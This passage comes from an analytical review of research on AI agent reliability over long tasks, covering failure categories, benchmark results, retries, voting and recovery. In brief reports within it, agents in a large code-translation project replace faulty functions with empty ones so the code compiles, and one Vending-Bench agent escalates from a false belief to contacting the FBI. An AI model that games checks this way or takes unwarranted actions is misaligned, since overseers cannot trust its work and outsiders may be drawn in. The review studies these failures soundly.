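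Success held up fairly well with a few added subtasks, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early in website tasks and later in operating system and database tasks, while success with the simulated robots fell steeply from the first additions. The researchers attribute failures on long tasks partly to small error rates that compound from step to step. But a constant error rate with no recovery would make success decline gradually, rather than level off and then drop.

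A plateau followed by a drop is more like the pattern expected from the fifth-error agent, which tolerates several errors and then fails. The same pattern could also appear if the added subtasks were harder than the original ones, or if the agent started to lose track of its instructions once tasks reached a certain length. HORIZON may show such drops more clearly than METR's suite because it uses longer versions of the same kinds of task.

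The researchers also sorted failures into seven categories: changes in the environment, misunderstood instructions, planning errors, errors carried over from earlier steps, false assumptions, limited memory, and forgetting, in which the agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context. They conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. However, their main results break the categories down by kind of work, not by task length. Limited memory, forgetting and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of the failures, so memory cannot have been the leading cause overall.

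One category is called "history error accumulation", but its examples don't show many small errors adding up. In one, an agent is stuck in a loop, clicking on something that does not respond. In another, an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from a table and then bases all its later analysis on that table. The agent is reusing a single error, much like a false belief. A high count in this category would therefore not be evidence of accumulation.

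A model assigned the categories, and Wang, Bai and colleagues checked its choices on 40 runs. It agreed with one human annotator more closely (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84) than two human annotators agreed with each other (0.61). The model may therefore have reproduced one person's way of reading the runs. A run can also belong to several categories, so the categories are useful for suggesting improvements but not for counting errors. The same is true of the categories in *TRACE*, where Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues sorted failures from about 10,000 runs by the ability the agent lacked: acting on a plan, monitoring its progress or judging the outcome.

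### Runs of thousands of messages

The runs described so far mostly last tens of steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could keep a simple business going for up to 2,000 messages. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day to operate it. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email, has an assistant stock the machine, and sets prices. The simulation ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

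None of this work is difficult on a single day, so failure should mostly reflect an inability to keep doing it day after day. The agent's context holds only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent can save notes and search them later. A typical run used about 25 million tokens. Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times and measured the value of the business at the end of each run.

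Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, who worked on it for five hours. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and finished with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 and also had a run with no sales. On average, Sonnet's runs stopped making sales after about 82% of the simulated days, and most other models stopped earlier.

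All the models had runs that derailed. They misread delivery dates, forgot orders or became absorbed in irrelevant problems, and they rarely recovered. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its instructions to stock the machine failed. It also wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the simulation. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote increasingly urgent emails and announced that the business had closed. When it was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

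This apparent collapse began with an ordinary false belief about a delivery. It did not have to end that way, because the agent could have waited for the email that announces when goods arrive. An account of the failure therefore also needs to explain why the agent escalated instead of checking.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when runs derailed and when the context became full, and they infer that limited memory did not cause the breakdowns. The result is evidence against the idea that agents simply fail as soon as their context fills up. But an agent only begins to lose old messages at that point, and losing one particular fact, such as an expected delivery date, might cause a failure hundreds of messages later. With five runs per model, a weak relation would also be hard to detect.

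Minor inefficiency did much less harm than derailment. Even in Sonnet's best run, the agent often ordered new goods when it already had some in storage. Vending-Bench has no pass mark, so such mistakes lower the profit without making the run fail. If the test had set a profit target, the same mistakes might have added up to failure.

Vending-Bench provides some of the clearest examples of breakdown, but its results are for models available in early 2025. They do not show how often 2026 models derail, and agents have since improved greatly on other long tasks. A successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and has a version in which several agents compete, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending operations across several sites.

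### Reading runs in hindsight

An annotator who knows that a run failed can nearly always find a mistake in it, but might have overlooked the same mistake if the agent had succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so finding an error does little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

The 71% figure depends on what counts as an error. Rahman and colleagues studied the same benchmark, and probably many of the same runs, but found a mistake in only 23% of successful terminal runs. They excluded slips that neither committed the agent to anything nor led away from a solution. Estimates of how often agents recover also depend on the definition, because counting more trivial slips means counting more recoveries.

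Models are unreliable at locating mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted the labels for Zhao and colleagues, found it in 7% and 25%. People corrected those drafts, and their labels agreed well with one another, but a draft can influence both of the people who check it. Wang and colleagues did not have people check Claude's labels. In 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible, the fault Claude chose was within one step of the one people had earlier marked as decisive.

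A more demanding test is to predict which runs will fail before they do. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used large collections of runs in which the same agent had attempted the same task several times. They scored monitors by the probability that a randomly chosen failed run is rated riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

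Earlier studies had reported scores of 0.85 to 0.94, but they compared runs on different tasks, so a monitor could score well by identifying hard tasks. For example, an agent solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A monitor that uses only these success rates scores 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives every attempt at that task the same risk. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same agent on the same task, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run. Prediction improved later in the run and was better for weaker agents.

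This seems at first hard to reconcile with a decisive error at step 7, because an early monitor should do much better than chance if the error were visible and the outcome already settled. One possibility is that the error is real but hidden, like the failed command to enter the repository, and can be seen only when a later step depends on it. The other is that many early mistakes do not settle the outcome. They may also occur in successful runs, and annotators may label them decisive only because they know the agent never repaired them.

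Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that a monitor has trouble detecting errors when it isn't told what the task requires. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of each run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. When the monitor was given only the task's name, it caught 18% of the runs that had passed lock-in. When it was also given the main requirements, it caught 29%, and its detection of false premises rose from 15% to 32%. But it still missed most cases, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. In Lee's data, successful and failed runs also differed little in the first half, at least in which tools the agents used.

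Mistakes start early, but users can make only limited use of this because early predictions of failure are poor. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early would be worthwhile only if a monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93 within a task. A monitor with a lower score would stop too many runs that would have succeeded.

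## Repeated attempts, error recovery and voting

Even when users cannot tell early which runs will fail, they can rerun the agent after a failure. The result is evidence about the cause, since a new attempt will often succeed if the first failed through bad luck, while every attempt will fail if the agent cannot do the task. Researchers have also restarted agents from a point just before or after a mistake, and have had many copies of a model vote on each step.

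### One success or all successes

Repeated attempts have two standard measures. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be right every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

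pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 20 of the 56 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 36%. Every set contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

Together, the measures show whether an agent fails sometimes on every task or always on the same ones, which an average success rate can't show. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs. If it has an even chance on every task, at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time, and all three succeed 12.5% of the time. If it always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the others, both figures are 50%. Two retries would fix three quarters of the failures in the first case and none in the second.

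Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but in all eight attempts on just under 25% of the tasks. They rightly took this as a sign of inconsistency. But if GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on only 2% of them, so some tasks must also have been much harder for it than others. Faulty tasks may exaggerate these differences, because an agent fails them every time. Later tests such as *SEATauBench* (2026) use corrected versions of the shop and airline tasks.

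Newer agents show the same mixture. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop software. Over ten attempts, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%. It therefore always failed about 22% of the tasks and had mixed results on about 42%. They also ran three models three times each:

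| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

If the task alone determined the outcome, the rate of succeeding on all three attempts would equal the rate of succeeding on one. The observed rates are 60% to 75% of the way from the rate expected if all tasks were equally difficult to that limit. Differences between tasks therefore matter more than chance here, but many outcomes still depend on chance.

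Some of that luck comes from outside the model. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models' token choices, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for two models and fell for the third. One of them, OpenCUA, still succeeded in 25.9% of single attempts but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three, so something in the environment must still have varied. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks Claude solved in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%.

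Vague instructions also caused failures. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state more clearly what the grading program would check, GPT-5's success rate on a single attempt rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. With the original instructions and up to five retries, it reached only 64.5% when the agent was told just that it had failed. Kimi K2.5 did better with retries (62.3%) than with clearer instructions (55.5%). An agent that guesses wrongly what a user wants may have made no error in its work, but its run still counts as a failure in every dataset.

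### Going back to before the mistake

A restart discards the steps that went well along with the mistake. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared restarting with resuming partway. It used OSWorld tasks that had been failed by EvoCUA-32B, an open-weight model trained to operate computers. Another model marked where each run first went wrong. EvoCUA then made five new attempts from each of four points: the beginning, the step before the mistake, an earlier step chosen at random, and a step chosen by a model.

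With the same number of attempts, EvoCUA did better starting from any of the partway points than restarting from the beginning. The advantage was largest with few attempts and shrank with more. This suggests that many runs were on course until the agent made a mistake that it would not necessarily repeat. Since even starting from a random earlier step beat restarting, part of the benefit probably comes from having less work left, which would help even if the risk of failure were the same at every step.

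In this test, the software restored the earlier state perfectly. That is often impossible in real work, and trying can cause new errors. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored to a checkpoint may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. The model writes its request again, and the new version may differ from the first, so a system that checks for duplicates may miss the repeat.

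Bang and colleagues also tested whether agents that have gone off course return to their earlier state without help. They used only successful runs that succeeded every time the same actions were replayed. Partway through each run, they had a model take it off course, then let the agent continue. The agent passed if it got back to the screen from before the detour and the rest of the original actions still completed the task. Even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom passed, and EvoCUA's average pass rate was below 1%. When the researchers told the agents to return and showed them the target screen, pass rates rose by about 18 percentage points on average.

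The paper concludes that agents can recover from errors but rarely do so unprompted. However, its test counts only a return to the earlier state as recovery. An agent that repaired the damage and finished the task another way would fail the test, so the low rates without prompting understate how often agents recover.

The gains on whole tasks were modest. An added recovery procedure raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on what information it received. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. The last two changes are small compared with the variation between repeated tests. A failed attempt to return to an earlier state can also do harm, because the agent may then act as if it had succeeded.

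### Carrying on after the mistake

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that agents had made on their own. They joined desktop tasks into long workflows in which the output of one task feeds the next, and collected 619 failed runs by six agents. For each run, they found the mistake that started the failure, and experts repaired any unrelated earlier ones. Each agent then resumed its own run between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake. It had the run's history but no warning about the mistake, and could take up to 100 more steps.

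Agents rarely recovered. GPT-5.5 did best when it resumed 20 steps after the mistake, but it still completed the task in at least one of three attempts in only 25.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7%, and none of the three smaller open-weight agents exceeded 6.4%. No agent noticed the mistake more than 44% of the time from any starting point. Noticing it helped little. On average, agents completed 15.6% of runs in which they recognised the mistake and 12.2% of those in which they did not. They often identified the problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. Rahman and colleagues found a similarly weak link between noticing and recovery in uninterrupted runs.

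These results suggest that a single error is often enough to make a run fail, since each history contained only one original mistake. The evidence is limited because every case came from a task that the agent had already failed, and some of those tasks may have been too hard for it even without the mistake. GPT-5.5 solved 85% of tasks from a clean start in at least one of three attempts, but those were the shorter tasks from which the researchers had built the workflows, so the gap between 85% and 25.5% doesn't measure the effect of the mistake.

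Hu and colleagues also suggest that recovery becomes harder between 20 and 25 steps after the mistake, when the screenshot of it drops out of the agent's context. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9% over that interval, but it was only 20.1% immediately after the mistake. The cases tested also differ depending on how many steps have passed since the mistake. Claude's fall from 7.7% to zero may involve a single task, since 1 in 13 is 7.7%.

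Their training experiment gives better evidence that unrepaired mistakes cause failures. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples in which an agent had made a mistake and a model then repaired it, which should raise the recovery rate in the three-state model. On the shorter tasks, started from scratch, the share it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on a similar amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows raised the share only to 13.8%. If the agent had failed mainly because its mistakes were irreparable, learning to repair them should have helped much less. Some of the gain may have come from a teacher model, which supplied the repair whenever the original model could not find one. Full recovery also remained rare, with a success rate of at most 4.7% when the trained model resumed its predecessor's failed runs.

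### Voting on a million steps

Voting can remove an error before later steps depend on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

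Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a new agent, each a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The agent received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system collected replies until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next agent. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

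The arithmetic explains why such a small lead was enough. Let p be the chance that one reply is right, and d the lead that the winner needs. In the worst case, all the wrong replies agree with each other, and the vote gives the right answer with probability

P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If 1% of replies are wrong, a million correct moves in a row is practically impossible without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough.

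Total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because each extra vote in the required lead divides the vote's error rate by roughly the same factor. If 1% of replies are wrong, that factor is about 100, so a task 100 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and total cost grows in proportion to s · ln(s).

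This depends on splitting the task into single steps. If each agent made a block of moves, two replies would agree only if every move in the block matched, and the cost would grow exponentially with block size. At a 1% error rate, blocks of 100 moves would roughly double the total cost, and blocks of 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000.

The system also discarded any reply that ran to more than 750 tokens or broke the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to change the average error rate much, but errors tended to fall on the same steps, which makes a vote more likely to pick a wrong answer. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The number was much higher when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting, and discarding such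 replies reduced it. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The experiment shows that a steady rate of small errors need not limit how long a task agents can complete, even when any single error would make the task fail. But the method depends on conditions that most work does not meet. Someone must know how to divide the task into steps. Here the prompt supplied the strategy, and a short computer program could have solved the whole puzzle. The system must also be able to tell when two answers agree, which is easy for a disk move but hard for a paragraph or a software design. Meyerson and colleagues have tried letting agents divide the task themselves, but so far they report only preliminary results, on multiplying large numbers.

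Voting also works only if the errors differ from one reply to the next. If 60% of replies contain the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct step from 40% to 23%. Voting may therefore do little about the false beliefs that ruin many runs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a missing program for a lack of permission, other copies of the model might well have drawn the same conclusion from the same error message.

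### Handing a long task to fresh agents

Some readers of Hamilton's curves argue that dividing a long task among several agents must make failure more likely. If the hazard is highest at the start of a task, each new agent begins again at the most dangerous point. This is correct if the hazard falls as an agent works. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and either one agent does a 40-hour job or four agents do 10 hours each:

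| Hazard during a run | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (shape parameter 0.7) | 16% | 6% |
| Stays constant | 6% | 6% |
| Rises (shape parameter 1.2) | 3% | 6% |

The argument doesn't hold if the apparent fall comes from the task mix effect. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks with constant hazards, one agent completed 22% of the eight-hour tasks. Eight agents working an hour each would also complete 22%, because the hazard does not depend on how long an agent has been working. Raising the pooled one-hour success rate of 64% to the eighth power would give 3%, which is too low because it treats each hour as a new draw from the mixture of easy and hard tasks, when a hard task stays hard for all eight hours.

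METR's data cannot show which case applies, because they do not record when a run went wrong. Meyerson and colleagues' system started a fresh agent for each of a million moves, and the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as they added disks, so fresh starts need not be harmful. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, models also lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. In both tasks, though, a short prompt can hold everything a fresh agent needs. An agent that takes over a half-finished program may have to work out how the code fits together, and could repeat its predecessor's early mistakes.

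Even if the hazard falls during a run, dividing the job can raise the chance of success when someone can check each part. Suppose the 40-hour job has a shape parameter of 0.7 and the agent gets three attempts at each 10-hour part. If failures are due to luck and the checks are reliable, each part succeeds 87.5% of the time, and all four succeed 59% of the time. Three attempts at the whole job, each by a single agent, would produce at least one success only 41% of the time, for the same maximum amount of work. If one part is beyond the agent's ability, the job will fail despite the extra attempts.

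## What changes from weaker to stronger models

A new model may complete longer tasks than its predecessor because it makes fewer errors or repairs more of them. Either improvement lengthens the 50% and 80% horizons by about the same factor. The model's survival curve may also change shape, so that reliability improves more at some task lengths than at others and one horizon lengthens more than the other.

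Horizons alone therefore don't show whether a stronger model makes fewer errors or recovers from them better. In Wang and colleagues' example of an agent that repairs most of its errors, the long-run hazard was about 0.46% per step. The hazard falls to about 0.24% if a successor makes half as many errors, or if it makes just as many but has a 55% chance of recovering at each step instead of 25%. Either change lengthens the 50% horizon from about 150 steps to about 290.

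Experiments can examine the two gains separately. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, larger models went longer without an error, and earlier mistakes had little effect on the Qwen3 thinking models. The evidence on recovery is more mixed. When Hu and colleagues had agents resume their own failed desktop runs, GPT-5.5 recovered far more often than three smaller open-weight agents, but Claude Opus 4.8 did little better than the smaller ones. Each agent had to fix its own mistakes, so some may have had harder ones to fix.

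### Horizons at 50% and 80% success

If models improved only through the first two gains, the 80% horizon would stay a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for three Claude models determine the shape parameter k of a Weibull curve that passes through each model's two horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% | 0.83 |
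| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% | 0.48 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 19% | at most 0.69 |

From Sonnet to Opus, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold and the 80% horizon less than twofold, so reliability seemed to fall behind. From Opus to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew nearly sevenfold. Nobody knows whether the 50% horizon grew faster or slower than that, because Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon is unknown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's judgement that the model was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. If its 50% horizon were 33 hours, the ratio between its two horizons would be the same as for Opus 4.5.

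These three values of k are not evidence of a trend, because METR measured Sonnet and Opus on its older suite and Mythos Preview on the enlarged one. The estimates are also sensitive to measurement error. If Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon were half the published figure, its implied k would be 0.68 instead of 0.48. METR's correction for inaccurate task lengths raised Opus 4.6's implied k by almost as much.

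The conversion also adds no information to METR's own fit, because both horizons come from the same logistic curve and the implied k is always 0.82 times that curve's steepness, β. When METR tested its curves on hidden tasks, the version that used the same steepness for every agent predicted best.

Hamilton's direct fit, which uses all of an agent's results instead of two points on a curve, gave Opus 4.5 a k similar to that of other agents. This contradicts the low value in the table. Ord notes that k, which sets the shape of the Weibull curve, changed little as models improved. He attributes the growth in horizons to a change in the curve's other parameter, which lowered the hazard at every task length. On this reading, stronger models make fewer errors, recover from them better, or both.

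A change of shape would not necessarily be an improvement. Ord points out that if two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. A user who needs 99% reliability would prefer the agent with the higher k.

### Consistent and random errors

Stronger models might also fail in a different way, for example by making the same mistake every time or by making a different one in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

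error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The paper calls the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model chooses the same wrong option every time, to 1, when all the error is random.

For software tasks, the researchers recorded which tests an agent's code passed. If the agent passes a given test with probability p, its average squared error on that test is 1 − p, which splits as follows:

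1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is bias² and the second is variance, so variance's share is p. Over many tests, the share equals the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt failed. Error-incoherence on these tasks therefore measures how much a retry could help.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repair and safety. When a model reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of its error was random. Difficulty alone could explain this, because models reason for longer on hard questions.

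To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. Error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both. In software repair, this means that the longer runs failed a more varied set of tests, while the shorter ones tended to fail the same tests. But the researchers did not set how long each run was, so whatever made some runs long may also have made them erratic.

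Measuring variance doesn't distinguish piled-up small errors from rare breakdowns. A single misreading and a dozen small slips both count as variance if they happen in only some runs. A false belief that the model forms in every run counts as bias. The results suggest that chance plays a larger part in failures on longer runs, so trying again may help when the result can be checked.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Total error fell with model size in every group. The share of error due to variance, or inconsistency, also fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

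Random error can shrink as models get larger even while its share of total error rises. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance, the random part, falls from 4 to 2, the random share rises from 50% to 67%. The Qwen3 results show only that random error shrank more slowly than consistent error on hard questions, although the paper's title and some of its language suggest that models get messier as they grow.

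Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, and every model's error-incoherence rose as it took more steps. They infer that models learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to carry out a long sequence of actions accurately. That may also be true of agents, but they compared model sizes only on multiple-choice questions and this artificial task. On software repair, they compared only three models, and the newer o4-mini started with higher error-incoherence than o3-mini.

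Averaging several answers reduces random error but not consistent error. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. They note that this is usually impractical for agents, because their actions change the environment and nobody can reset it for another attempt.

### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* whether agents had become more dependable as their scores rose over two years. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 GAIA research questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had found free of errors.

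Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made some tool calls fail. Their overall score averages consistency between runs, robustness to these changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They report safety separately so that the average does not hide a rare but serious failure.

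Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

Another explanation lies in the measure. For each task, outcome consistency is

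(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The value is 1 if every run succeeds, but also if every run fails. Suppose an old agent always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its consistency is a perfect 1. A new agent always solves 60% of the tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 40%, so with enough runs its consistency is 0.6. The new agent has three times as many tasks on which a user can depend on it, but a lower consistency score.

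Consistency can therefore drop for a while as agents improve, because tasks they never solved become tasks they sometimes solve. This would reconcile the result with METR's finding that 80% horizons have grown about as fast as 50% horizons. On a fixed set of tasks, though, consistency should rise again once an agent solves most of them every time. The latest models had not reliably reached that point on either benchmark. The overall score also includes how similar an agent's actions and costs are from run to run, which matters for auditing and budgeting but not for whether the work gets done.

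The study also tested recovery more directly by introducing faults, such as errors in tool calls, with a 20% chance. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy. Visible technical errors, which left earlier agents repeating failed commands, now seem to do little damage on these benchmarks. Many models still lost accuracy when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

The latest models were also better calibrated, succeeding about 80% of the time when they reported 80% confidence. However, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help a user find the failures. Models became better at telling their good runs from bad ones on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones. On τ-bench, recent models also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's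 identity. The most common violation among all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Long tasks in real work

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real projects difficult, such as vague goals, and they also leave out the people who step in when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on coding agents that the company's own researchers use. From January to July, the agents' success rates generally rose across several bands of task length. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

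A METR run includes no such help, so the success rates are not comparable. If agents succeeded on 70% of these tasks, they would have succeeded without help on less than 35%. They could have managed more alone if some of the interventions were unnecessary. OpenAI does not say what the interventions were for. A researcher may have got an agent out of a loop, corrected a bad plan or changed the request. An AI classifier also judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes.

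Naam reads OpenAI's data more pessimistically, as showing that the length of research task agents complete with 80% reliability has stayed flat. That length could stay flat even if success rates rose, for example if success on four-hour tasks went from 50% to 70%, which is still below 80%. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hold success rates down. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, though high-level planning still accounts for very little of what the agents write.

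*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is far more optimistic. It describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He estimates that translating the 535,496 lines of code would have taken three engineers about a year. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, it took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices.

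During the 11-day project, up to 64 agents worked at once on separate pieces, rather than one agent working coherently throughout. For each piece, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, so they were less likely to adopt its assumptions. Bun's existing test suite, with over a million checks, then showed what still didn't work. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

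This arrangement let the agents make thousands of mistakes without ruining the project. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the system treated as a list of tasks. But Sumner had to solve some problems himself. Within two minutes of starting the full translation, agents were running commands that interfered with one another's files, and he had to forbid them all to use those commands. Later, agents that he had told to make the code compile replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it. For most of the 11 days he watched the output for problems like these.

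The finished code passed every test, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any. By July, users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The project is good evidence that agents can now repair large numbers of errors when reliable tests exist. It provides little evidence of how often a single agent breaks down, because the system could detect one agent's bad work and give the job to another.

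*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on work that had no test suite to check whether it succeeded. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, received the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

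The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers fixed. Before the trial, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but this did not happen. In the Vending-Bench runs of early 2025, by contrast, every model derailed at least once, although the task was very different.

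The agents' judgement failed. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents rejected these after tests on small or artificial datasets. In one run, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

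This looks much like the early false beliefs in shorter runs. The agent draws a bad conclusion near the start, then works competently from it for days. It could have corrected the mistake for most of that time, since it had the money and the hours to test its first ideas properly.

The agents also had warnings from an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. Through about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents sometimes ran an experiment that a reviewer had asked for, and one of these experiments overturned a paper's main claim. More often, they narrowed their claims and added caveats. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that had praised their early drafts.

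Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a weakness in one model or program is unlikely to explain them. Two papers are still a small sample. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the work and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But both submissions also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to reject them without review.

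The Bun agents and the research agents both received plenty of criticism, but of different kinds. A failing test points to something specific to fix, and rerunning it shows whether the fix worked. A reviewer who says the evidence is too weak may be asking the agent to abandon several days of work, and no test can confirm that the next idea will be better.

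## What each failure pattern does to forecasts from task length

The task-length argument extrapolates the task length at which agents succeed half the time. Many employers would want a much higher success rate before handing over a job without checking the result. How long they would have to wait depends on how fast that length grows and on how agents fail.

### How fast horizons are growing

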